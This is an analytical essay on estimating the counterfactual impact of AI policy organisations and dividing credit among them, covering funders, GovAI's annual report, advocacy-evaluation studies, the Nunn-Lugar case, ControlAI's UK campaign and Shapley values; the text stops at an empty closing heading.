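# Judging the Counterfactual Impact of AI Policy Work and Dividing Credit for It

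## What has to be judged, and why it is hard

AI policy groups, mostly non-profits, try to influence what governments and AI companies do about artificial intelligence. They publish research, brief officials, comment on draft laws and train people who later take jobs in government. Staff deciding which of these activities to continue, and funders deciding which groups to support, need to know what changed because of the work. This is hard to establish because a law or a budget has many causes, and most of the people who saw how it came about have a stake in the answer.

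### Who pays for the work

Several funders in this field have changed their names or closed funds since late 2025. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports giving more than $4 billion with Good Ventures across all causes. The smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Longview Philanthropy advises major donors. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), a newer funder in this field, has announced a $100 million initiative on emerging technology and security.

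Small donors have lost two ways to fund the field. EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page, that it was closing the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made grants since 2017, and opening the Transformative AI Fund in its place. Policy work was part of the reason. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grants close to policy and advocacy were among those that took a disproportionate amount of the host charity's time and exposed it to disproportionate legal risk. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its public *Emerging Challenges Fund*, to which more than 2,000 donors had contributed since August 2022, according to the fund's page.

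Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, had relied on these two funds for its own catastrophic-risk fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can's researchers decided they could not apply their evaluation of the LTFF to a new team with a different scope. They approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found one ready for evaluation.

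### Impact, attribution and contribution

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the group or grant been absent:

impact = outcome with the group − outcome without the group

Nobody can observe the second term. An evaluator has to estimate it, and most disputes about impact are disputes about that estimate.

Attribution means assigning an outcome, or a share of it, to a particular actor. Contribution means that an actor was one of the causes, with no claim about the size of its share. The glossary in the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* makes a similar distinction, defining contribution as an effect that is difficult to isolate from other causes acting at the same time.

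Suppose two groups send the same amendment to the same legislator, and either letter alone would have been enough to get it passed. Both groups contributed, but neither had any counterfactual impact on its own, because the amendment would still have passed if only the other had written. If neither had written, it would have failed, so together they had a large counterfactual impact. Splitting the credit between them is a problem of attribution, for which game theory offers rules such as the Shapley value. Proof that a group contributed therefore doesn't establish whether it had counterfactual impact, and a funder should check which of the two a grantee's evidence supports.

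### What an organisation can report

Several steps separate a group's daily work from a safer world. The group produces outputs, such as reports, briefings and meetings. Officials may take these up by using the research, asking for advice or appointing one of the group's staff to a committee. Take-up may lead to a policy outcome, which is a change in what a government does, such as a law, an amendment or a budget. The policy outcome may reduce the risk that motivated the work.

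GovAI, a research and training organisation based in London, spent $11.9 million in 2025, with Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview among its funders. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) comes from an interested party, but it is detailed. Most of it covers outputs: 28 publications, eight other pieces, a series of events and a three-month fellowship that drew 18,000 applications. Even these counts are not fully consistent, since the director's opening note gives 74 fellows and the chapter on training gives 81.

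GovAI can also report take-up of its staff's expertise. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Other staff gave expert opinions through the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and GovAI lent people to the UK's technology department and to the OECD. This is better evidence than a publication count, because officials had to want the help.

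GovAI does not name a clause of the Code, or any other rule, that would read differently without its help. To find one, an outsider would need the successive drafts, a record of who proposed which wording, and some idea of whether another drafter would have proposed the same thing soon afterwards.

The gap is wider still for effects on risk. GovAI researcher Luca Righetti estimated that if AI gave many more science graduates certain biological skills, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Estimating GovAI's own effect on that risk would also require knowing which safeguard somebody adopted because of GovAI and how much of the added risk it removes. GovAI provides neither, and it would be surprising if it could.

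The same caution applies to the training figures. About 60% of GovAI's alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. But with some 220 applications for every place, GovAI was choosing from a pool in which many people might have found such jobs anyway, and the 60% figure has no comparison group. The public-health article *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) says that counts of visits and fact sheets are necessary but reveal little about an advocate's influence on what a policymaker thinks or does.

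### Why policy resists measurement

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011), an influential essay, compares two American campaigns. Advocates of health-care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalition-building, media work and grassroots pressure before Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Advocates of a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions worked for more than a decade. They had a former vice-president with an Oscar-winning film, a coalition united behind one plan and substantial support from large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt allow that the difference may have been mainly luck. If so, an evaluator who judged the campaigns by their results would draw the wrong lesson from both.

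That evaluator would also find it hard to say whose work mattered on the winning side. Some causes of the health-care law lay outside the campaign, including research at Dartmouth College on containing costs and general progressive organising around candidates. In advocacy, one organisation often benefits from another's earlier work, so the wins a group claims may include some that others produced and leave out some it deserves credit for.

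Timing also makes impact hard to judge. A cause can sit off the agenda for decades and then move abruptly, and the interim milestones that funders like to see can mislead. A small bill may satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or an early victory may rouse the opposition. Even after a law passes, it may not last. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous but was gradually undone, while airline deregulation endured. An evaluator of the tax campaign could have reached one verdict in 1987 and a quite different one years later.

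Each campaign also happens only once, under conditions that will not recur. A legislator who champions a bill may lose office in a scandal, or a news story may put a stalled proposal in the headlines. Tactics also lose their effect once they become common, as when flooding Congress with phone calls stopped working as a sign of mass support because everyone did it. In a 2023 conversation with a consultancy, published as Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared the position of a polluter facing advocates to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates need to have a bullet loaded when their opportunity comes, but chance mostly decides what happens on a given day. On most days, an evaluator sees no result whether the advocates were prepared or not.

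Much of the evidence is in private conversations. Open Philanthropy commissioned the historian Benjamin Soskis to study the health-care campaign, particularly Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition that raised more than $47 million, including $26.5 million from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies. His study, *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*, draws on 36 interviews. Many were off the record or on background, and he had less success reaching congressional staff than foundation officials, so he could not independently verify some of what HCAN and its funders told him about their dealings with lawmakers. AI policy has the same problem. GovAI held its Paris reception on companies' safety frameworks and its roundtable on Britain's place in AI under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what.

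The people who do talk have reasons to slant their accounts. Teles and Schmitt warn that advocates have strong incentives to overstate their own importance, and that their peers tend to be too harsh about competitors and too kind about friends. Soskis relied most heavily on books by HCAN's executive director and its Pennsylvania director, and drew considerably on an evaluation that Atlantic had paid for. Other people would rather have less credit. Atlantic's founding donor, Chuck Feeney, grew unhappy with the foundation's visible role in the campaign and doubted that anyone could tell whether it had made a difference. An official who took a clause from an outside group may also prefer not to say so.

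Teles and Schmitt propose that funders judge a whole portfolio over the longest feasible period instead of judging single projects. Better still, they would have funders judge organisations by whether they adapt when circumstances change, whether peers listen to them, and whether policymakers take them seriously. They see a good evaluator as similar to an intelligence analyst who weighs unreliable informants against one another. This approach suits policy work better than a scorecard does, but it doesn't settle the original question. Reputations come from the same interested people, and a funder still needs some reason to think that well-regarded organisations change policy.

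### The 2013 inquiry

GiveWell met these problems when it began to consider grants for policy work. In *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that policy work was attractive because governments spend so much that a small percentage shift in their budgets could justify very large philanthropic spending. But he thought proven, repeatable methods were unlikely, because one side's policy win is usually another side's loss.

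In GiveWell's *The track record of policy-oriented philanthropy* (2013), Karnofsky asked whether there were compelling cases in which philanthropy deserved full or partial credit for a major policy change, and whether it succeeded often enough to give a good return. For this purpose he counted any policy change that philanthropists caused as a success, whether or not the new policy did any good.

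Karnofsky quoted Teles and Schmitt's account of health-care reform as an example of slow, diffuse influence. A rough calculation is possible for another case, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's campaign against smoking. The foundation began the campaign in 1991, was spending about $20 million a year by 1993, saw little progress until after 1996 and spent about $700 million in all. Its evaluation estimated that the campaign had reduced the number of smokers by between 5.3 and 14.2 million. Taking 10 million gives a cost of $70 for each person who stopped smoking, compared with the roughly $80 that GiveWell's top charity needed to add one year of life. Karnofsky had not vetted these figures and used them only to show what such claims imply. The cost per person depends heavily on how much of the reduction the foundation caused. If it caused only a tenth, the cost is $700 a person, and he thought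 the true share would be extremely hard to establish.

Karnofsky concluded that none of the claimed successes looked easy to assess, and that the largest and most prominent generally looked hardest. He found no study that had systematically examined a large number of philanthropic efforts. In the comments, Aaron Dorfman of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which has an interest in a favourable answer, pointed to a three-year project that had documented 400 policy wins and a return of $115 for every dollar. Karnofsky called it the most systematic attempt he had seen and asked for the evidence that the groups had caused the wins. He was right to ask, because the $115 figure is only as reliable as the judgement that they did.

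GiveWell went ahead anyway. Karnofsky thought a given sum of money seemed to "mean more" in policy than in direct aid or scientific research, so a funder could become a significant player with less money. One commenter objected that low spending proves nothing if donors already send money where it does the most good, and Karnofsky answered that giving is very far from that efficient. The argument is rough, as he acknowledged. It is about how crowded the field was, so it weakens as new money arrives, which is now happening in AI policy.

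Later case studies showed the same difficulty. Soskis's first completed study, on a health-care programme for homeless people, gave Open Philanthropy a more complex picture than the short published success story, which had made the project's impact look larger. On the Affordable Care Act, Griffes (2015), in *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, reported Soskis's view that philanthropy as a whole had played a critical part, but that the part of any one funder could not be separated out. Several major histories of the law give philanthropy little causal weight. By contrast, Philanthropy Roundtable's *$27 Million to Pass Obamacare* repeats the claim that the law would probably have failed without Atlantic's money, since the Senate passed it without a vote to spare. That may be true, but with so narrow a margin, every group that secured even one senator's vote can make the same claim, and all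 of these claims can be true at once.

### What a usable claim specifies

A funder learns almost nothing from the claim "We helped shape the bill", because anyone who testified at a hearing could say it. A claim that other people can check has to name an outcome specific enough for a stranger to verify, such as a clause or an appropriation. It needs a date, because many policies would have been adopted later without the group, and in those cases the group's impact is the time gained. It has to describe what would have happened without the group, including what officials, other groups and other donors would have done. It should also give the claimant's confidence as a probability.

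Suppose a group claims that if it had not sent its draft to the committee in March 2026, the bill would have passed that June without a duty to report AI incidents, and a later bill would have added the duty in June 2028. The group gives this a 25% probability. If the group is right, its impact is two years of incident reporting, not reporting for as long as the duty lasts. If it had no effect in the other 75% of cases, its expected impact is six months of reporting. A funder who doubts the claim can dispute a specific part of it. For example, another group might have had the same draft ready, or the later bill might have passed in 2027.

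## Estimating what would have happened without the organisation

An evaluator with a precise claim, such as the one about incident reporting, can assess it in five steps. The first is to specify the outcome, and the second is to write down the chain of events by which the group is supposed to have caused it. The third is to list the other ways the outcome could have come about. The fourth is to collect documents and testimony that would look different depending on which account is right. The last is to estimate when the outcome would have happened, if at all, without the group.

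The estimate starts with specifying the outcome, because otherwise the organisation claiming credit chooses it afterwards. *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy* (Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues, 2013) describes a group that wants friendlier rules for charter schools. The group claims any movement in that direction as a victory, ignores the areas where nothing changed, and never documents which of its actions made the difference. The paper calls this standard practice when advocacy groups evaluate themselves.

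### Documents and witnesses

For a clause in a bill, the causal chain might run from an email with a draft attached, to an aide who read it, to the first version of the bill with similar wording. Each link should leave a trace. The rival explanations are usually easy to list: a civil servant had already written the clause, another group sent similar text, the minister had decided months earlier, or the drafters copied a foreign law. Evaluators do better to write this list before looking at the evidence, because if they start from the group's own files, they will mostly find evidence of the group's role.

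Dates can rule out many claims of influence. If the clause appears in a draft from January and the group wrote in February, the group's submission was not its source. Groups can also make their influence easier to trace. A former policy worker advises giving every proposal, bill or new body a distinctive name, since officials who adopt the name leave evidence of where they found it. The name can still mislead, because an official may borrow a good one for something already planned.

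A forecast written in advance also helps, though it rarely settles what would have happened without the organisation. One advocacy group pressed the World Health Organization to speed up its approval of a malaria vaccine, and expected the approval in January at the earliest. Approval came a few days before Christmas, and the group's head could not say whether the pressure had worked or the forecast had been wrong.

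Evaluators should interview some people the group did not nominate, such as officials who handled the text, rival organisations and opponents of the measure. An evaluator learns more by asking them why the decision went as it did, and seeing whether they mention the group, than by asking whether the group was helpful. Officials may overstate the help because they have reasons to be polite to people who advise them for free. Having many sources does not make the evidence independent. The evaluation of the Hewlett Foundation's nuclear security grants drew on 35 interviews and 720 reports, but grantees and the foundation's officers wrote the reports, and the interviewees included staff and grantees as well as outside experts.

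### A survey with an invented group

Another problem with asking many people to rate a group's influence is that nobody knows what score a group with no influence would get. To find out, Whitehurst and colleagues, in a study published by the Brookings Institution, asked legislators and political insiders in Louisiana to rate how much each group on a list had influenced a 2012 law expanding school choice. The list included an advocacy group that did not exist.

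The invented group scored well above the minimum. Respondents apparently give moderate marks to any group that sounds plausible, so a real group with a middling score in an ordinary survey may have had no influence. The state business association was rated the most influential, and three foundation-funded groups that supported the law also scored higher than the invented group. The teachers' union and the school boards' association, which opposed the law, scored only slightly higher than the invented group.

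The method is cheap, and a short version that asks people only to rank the groups gave almost the same results as the 42-item questionnaire. But respondents rated groups on their own side more highly, and they could not tell the groups' tactics apart even when these differed a good deal. The losing side may also have scored low because respondents reasoned backwards from who won. The main limitation is that the survey measures perceived influence, so a group can score well above the placebo even if the bill would have passed without it. A powerful governor backed this law, and Whitehurst and colleagues accept that the groups may not have been decisive.

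### Process tracing and the Nunn-Lugar Act

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by comparing how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The higher the ratio of the first likelihood to the second, the more the evidence supports the claim. A senator's thank-you letter to a group is weak evidence that the group influenced a bill, because the letter is likely either way. A spelling mistake from the group's draft is very unlikely to appear in the bill unless somebody copied the draft.

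The Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and destroy Soviet nuclear weapons, is a good case to practise on. Philanthropists often cite it, and *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) gathers accounts from the people involved. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, had paid for a Harvard study of what might happen to the Soviet arsenal as the country broke up. One claim to test is that Congress would not have passed the Act that year without this study.

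The sequence of events supports it. In mid-November Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had to withdraw a similar proposal for lack of support. Six days later the study's director, Ashton Carter, briefed Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, and two days after that he repeated the briefing to 16 senators. The Senate passed the new version by 86 votes to 8 before the end of the month. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change of Senate opinion they had experienced. The failed proposal serves as a rough control, since the same Congress faced the same problem only a few days earlier.

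But this control is imperfect, because other things changed besides the study. Lugar's support made the effort bipartisan. A Soviet deputy minister and two analysts from Moscow were also in Washington describing the danger, and one dissertation on the Act credits the Soviet visitors more than anyone else with conveying the urgency. Given those events, a sudden reversal was fairly likely even if the study had no effect, so the sequence is much weaker evidence that the study mattered.

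The strongest evidence against crediting the study with the idea comes from Carter himself. He and William Perry, a fellow scholar who was at the meeting, recalled that the two senators and their aides "were working on a similar scheme for joint action" when the briefing took place, which would be very surprising if the study had given them the idea. Their recollection is credible because they had every reason to claim more credit. An account published by the Commonwealth Club, a Californian public-affairs forum, says instead that the Harvard and Stanford scholars conceived the approach, and lists the senators' aides only as other early contributors. But Carter and Perry are among the scholars it praises, so their conflicting recollection deserves more weight.

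The evidence on whether the study influenced the content of the law is mixed. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft the bill with three of the aides, so the study probably shaped the text, although Soskis did not establish how much. But a former member of the Harvard team said that Carter had not come to pitch any particular programme and that Nunn's interest had speeded up the research, so influence also ran from Nunn to the study.

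The narrower claim that the study sped up the law still stands. Soskis judged that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Congress had only days left before its recess, so even a short delay would have pushed the law into the following year, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. Carnegie's own impact also depends on whether the Harvard team would have found other money for the research, which Soskis left open.

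### Putting numbers on a claim

An invented example shows how the pieces combine. A group says that its draft was the source of a clause in an AI bill. Before looking at the text, an evaluator gives this a 30% chance. The clause turns out to share an unusual phrase with the draft. The evaluator thinks such a match is 60% likely if the draft was the source and 10% likely if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the draft was the source is now

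(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

That establishes a probable contribution, but counterfactual impact also depends on whether somebody else would have supplied the clause in time for the same bill. If there is a 60% chance that nobody would have, the chance that the bill would have passed without the clause, had the organisation not done its work, is 0.72 × 0.60, or about 43%. If a later bill would have added the clause three years afterwards, the expected gain is 0.43 × 3, or about 1.3 extra years in force.

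The result is sensitive to the probability of a match when the draft was not the source. If the phrase was already circulating in government papers, that probability might be 30%, which would lower the 72% to 46% and the gain to about ten months. An evaluator will improve the estimate more by spending a day finding out where else the phrase appears than by collecting five more testimonials.

The three-year delay needs as much scrutiny. Charity evaluators have typically assumed, with little evidence, that a policy win gains about five extra years of the policy. An economist tested such assumptions on more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Chance largely decides votes this close, so the policies that narrowly failed show what would have happened to those that narrowly passed if they had failed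 too. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed policies were adopted in the first years or decades after the vote, but the gap then narrowed more slowly. The most likely reason is that people stop paying attention once a vote is over.

On this evidence, a missed chance may not come back for a long time. Suppose that if the invented clause had failed, it would have had a 60% chance of returning after three years and a 40% chance of staying out for the next twenty. The average delay is then 9.8 years, and the expected gain rises from 1.3 years to 4.2.

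These findings may well not apply to AI legislation. The economist found less persistence for issues that attracted more interest after the vote, as AI seems very likely to, and thought that a failed bill in Congress was somewhat more likely than a failed referendum to return in a weaker form. A clause can also remain law long after the technology it describes has fallen out of use. So the research doesn't justify replacing an estimate of three years with one of a hundred. It does mean that anyone who assumes a policy was coming soon anyway, or that it wasn't, needs to give evidence for that.

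### What the lobbying literature can offer

The obvious source for the example's 30% starting point is academic research on how often lobbying succeeds. Animal Ask, which advises animal charities on campaigns, reviewed this research and found it disappointing. Out of more than 4,500 search results, only 16 papers had a usable estimate of success. The estimates in the 14 observational papers clustered around 50%, but most issues have a winning side and a losing side, so the figure would be about the same if chance decided the outcomes.

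Only one of the 16 papers measured counterfactual impact. In that experiment, an anti-smoking coalition emailed 72 state legislators in New Hampshire and did not email 71 others. On the final vote, 50% of the emailed legislators and 42% of the others supported a workplace smoking ban. With so few legislators, chance alone would often produce a gap of about eight points, at least in a simple comparison of the two percentages. Animal Ask advises against using success rates from the literature and suggests expert judgement or panels of skilled forecasters instead.

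A group's budget is also a poor guide to whether it won. Hillier's *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work* reports that the best-known study of the question, by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, found no meaningful relationship between spending and lobbying success. This doesn't rule out an effect, since both sides may spend more on the fights that are hardest to win.

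The kind of issue seems to matter more. Hillier also reports the political scientist Christine Mahoney's results for 65 American cases, in which lobbyists fully achieved their aims 60% of the time on niche issues, 33% on issues affecting a large sector and 7% on system-wide issues. About 81% of those defending the status quo had at least partial success, compared with 41% of those seeking change. These figures still measure only how often lobbyists got what they wanted. Animal Ask points out that a lobby defending a law nobody was going to repeal would be counted as successful even though it had no impact.

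Narrower base rates are more useful. In a small pilot study of animal-related bills in two Australian parliaments, Animal Ask found that every government bill passed and no bill from any other member did. It attributed this to strong party discipline, which Britain also has.

### The ControlAI comparison

Without a reliable general rate, an evaluator can compare a campaign with similar ones. In 2026 lgonza and a co-author did this on the EA Forum for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Between December 2024 and May 2026, ControlAI persuaded 125 British legislators to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. That is about 94 a year, or 31 for each of its roughly three parliamentary staff. Lgonza and the co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns, judged ControlAI to be among the fastest and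 most efficient, and concluded that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction.

They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. Much of the data also comes from ControlAI. The figures are therefore worth checking, and the post gives enough detail to do so. The last column here is each campaign's yearly total divided by the range of parliamentary staff that lgonza lists.

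| Campaign | Supporters counted | Period | Per year | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (climate bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |

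ControlAI's lead in efficiency depends on the staff count. Zero Hour was more efficient than ControlAI if it had one parliamentary worker, but less efficient if it had two. Counting everyone on the payroll puts the People's Pledge ahead of ControlAI. The 4 to 6 people at the People's Pledge each recruited 15 to 22 legislators per year, while ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees each recruited 6 to 10.

The campaigns also counted different kinds of supporters. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. ControlAI therefore recruited roughly 35 MPs a year, the same pace as Zero Hour and well under half that of the People's Pledge. The table omits two of the eight comparators, which recruited local councillors and ordinary voters.

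The supporters also agreed to different things. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, which is easy for an MP to do. Lgonza rates ControlAI's request as demanding, but the statement calls on the UK to keep an existing promise to regulate, so a government backbencher may be fairly comfortable signing it. Still, ControlAI matched the climate campaigns' pace, which is impressive because it began with no parliamentary contacts and an unfamiliar subject, while those campaigns had years of public concern behind them.

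Lgonza describes all eight comparators as well known and relatively successful. The comparison leaves out campaigns that gathered signatures quickly and then achieved nothing, so a funder cannot use it to learn how often signatures lead to laws.

There is also no estimate of what the signatories would have done otherwise. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign, but people who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who decline. Lgonza and the co-author concede that some might have reached similar views anyway as news coverage of AI grew, but argue that ControlAI was clearly the major contributor because legislators had spoken out so strongly only in the UK. This is obviously right for the signatures, since the statement is ControlAI's own. It is harder to tell whether signatories now speak, vote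 or table amendments differently. ControlAI could find out by inviting legislators in random order and comparing those it had reached with those still waiting.

The post's other caveats are sensible. Sign-ups are not policy, the search for earlier coalitions of this kind was not exhaustive, and the data cannot separate the effect of ControlAI's method from that of its skill in using it. The conclusion about cost-effectiveness is less cautious, since the post gives neither a budget nor an estimate of any change in risk.

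### What became of NC12

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled NC12, an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI had helped draft it, and it was the campaign's strongest evidence of progress towards policy. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in a catastrophic emergency. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold drills. Ministers would have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. Eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored the amendment.

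The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, the minister replied that the bill already let the government direct regulated organisations on national security grounds, including requiring one "to cease using and isolate an AI model". MPs never voted on the amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the government defeated three other proposals in votes before the bill passed its third reading.

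So NC12 produced no change in the bill at that stage. ControlAI can fairly point to a debate and to a minister's statement, on the record, that the existing powers could reach an AI model. Even if MPs had accepted the amendment, its impact would have been only what it added to those powers, mainly the equipment, the drills and the reports. The Australian pilot would also lead one to expect this outcome for a proposal without government backing. Lgonza's own figures support that expectation, since the AI industry had at least 530 meetings with ministers between late 2024 and late 2025, while ControlAI, which concentrates on backbenchers, had about one.

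If the final Act includes anything on AI, several people will be able to claim credit for it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists another amendment from the same debate, which would have sent data on incidents involving "autonomous or adaptive systems" to the government's AI Security Institute. Written evidence to the committee on the bill had used almost the same phrase. The amendment may have come from that evidence, or both drafters may just have read the same documents. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that Baroness Kidron then tabled an amendment in the Lords to test whether the bill covers chatbots.

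## Dividing credit among several actors

Even when an evaluator has estimated every group's counterfactual impact correctly, the estimates can't be added together. If three groups were each necessary for a law worth 90, in whatever unit the evaluator uses, each can truthfully claim 90. A funder who paid for all three and added up their reports would get 270, three times the law's value. Two interchangeable groups, like the pair that sent a legislator the same amendment, can each correctly be assigned zero impact, even if the law is worth 90.

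### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, shares out the whole result exactly once. Imagine the actors joining one at a time, and credit each with whatever value appears when it joins. Do this for every possible order and take the average. As a formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit due to actor i, and n is the number of actors. S is any set of the other actors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of actors in it. v(S) is the value the members of S would produce by themselves, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added, so the second bracket is the value i adds by joining. The symbol ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the actors in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before i. Σ means adding up the results for every possible S.

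For example, a legislator might need help from at least one of two advocacy groups, A and B, to pass a law worth 90. The three actors can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Who completes the law |
|---|---|
| Legislator, A, B | A |
| Legislator, B, A | B |
| A, legislator, B | Legislator |
| B, legislator, A | Legislator |
| A, B, legislator | Legislator |
| B, A, legislator | Legislator |

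The legislator completes the law in four of the six orders and gets 60. Each group completes it in one order and gets 15. The counterfactual impacts are 90 for the legislator and 0 for each group.

This is the only rule with all four of the following properties. First, the credits add up to the total value. Second, two actors who would add the same value to any set of others get the same credit. Third, an actor who never adds anything gets nothing. Fourth, an actor's credit for two separate results combined is the sum of their credits for each. The third property does not follow from the others, although Sempere suggests in *Shapley values* that it does. Splitting every result equally among everyone present satisfies the other three but gives credit to actors who add nothing.

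### Sempere's and Manheim's arguments

Sempere's main argument is that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good in total. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. Each can claim an impact of 15 for the joint project, because it would have failed without their contribution, but only 10 for a separate one. If both maximise counterfactual impact, they would choose the joint project and produce 15 instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to the better choice.

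The rule also removes the advantage of arriving last. If a government builds vaccination clinics that few people use, and a charity then sends reminders that fill them, the charity may want to claim every extra vaccination. The government could have made the same claim if the charity had been ready first and the clinics had come later. Sempere points out that the Shapley value is the same in both cases. If ten people each release a copy of a harmful AI model, and any one copy would have done all the damage, none of them is to blame under counterfactual impact, but each is responsible for a tenth of the damage under the Shapley value.

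In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Manheim worries about many funders each considering only their own counterfactual impact. Suppose three teams are developing a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If every funder compares 12.5% of the vaccine's value with the cost of its own team, all three may decline to fund an effort that was clearly worth making.

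A commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If the others might drop out, the team should raise its estimate. On this view, counterfactual reasoning is fine, and the funders' mistake is a bad forecast of what the others will do. That seems correct, but making a good forecast is difficult in practice because each funder's forecast depends on what the others forecast about it.

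### Why credit is a poor guide to action

Suppose group A already has the money and staff it needs and will certainly help the legislator. A funder who pays for group B because its Shapley value is 15 then adds nothing to the outcome. If A instead has a 20% chance of failing, and B would succeed in that case, paying for B adds 0.2 × 90, or 18. The funder calculates this by comparing what would happen with and without B, without using the Shapley value.

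The philosopher Toby Ord made the same objection to the example of Alice and Bob. Once Bob has irrevocably paid his $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can add 15 by joining him or 10 by acting independently, so she should join him. Ord would use Shapley values only while other people's decisions are still open, and treat settled decisions as part of the background. Manheim agreed, but replied that large funders meet the same partners year after year, so the partners' decisions are seldom final.

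Shapley values can mislead even when every decision is still open. In another example from the discussion of Manheim's essay, success is worth 8, each attempt costs 2 and has a 50% chance of working, and three groups could try. The expected net value is 2 with one or two attempts, but only 1 with three. Each group's Shapley value is then 1/3, which is positive, so all three would go ahead. Vasco Grilo, who had worked out the formula, replied that a positive value means only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that a group should also consider other uses of its money.

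The simplest solution is for the three groups to agree that only one or two of them will try. A fully coordinated community can be treated as a single actor, and a single actor's Shapley value equals its counterfactual impact. This approach suits a few non-profits with the same goals and funder, but not a legislator, an AI company and a trade association, because they want different things.

Manheim eventually conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" and edited the essay, but still objected that advice to model counterfactuals better amounts to "get the correct answer". The concession was right about choosing actions. A funder deciding on its next grant should estimate what the grant would change, given what others are likely to do. Shapley values are useful afterwards, when several parties want to divide credit without counting anything twice.

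### Who counts as an actor

Even for that purpose, the answer depends on which actors someone chooses to list, and it can change when nothing about the law has. If the legislator's chief aide was also indispensable, adding the aide to the list cuts each advocacy group's credit from 15 to 7.5. If the two groups merge, their combined credit rises from 30 to 45.

Sempere found the same effect in the vaccination example. If the government counts as one actor, a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each. If the government counts as ten bodies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. Two evaluators who agree on the facts can therefore report very different cost-effectiveness for the same work.

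Credit is even harder to divide when some of the actors are opponents. Suppose an advocacy group would have won a law worth 90, but a trade association got it weakened to 60. If the evaluator leaves the association out, the group's credit is 60. If the evaluator includes it, the group's Shapley value is 75 and the association's is −15. The group then has more credit than the law is worth, because it also gets credit for withstanding the opposition. The association presumably thinks the law is harmful and would reverse the signs. As one of Manheim's commenters observed, Shapley values are well defined only where the actors agree on what is valuable. Where they disagree, the evaluator has to state whose values the calculation uses.

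### Funders, grantees and other donors

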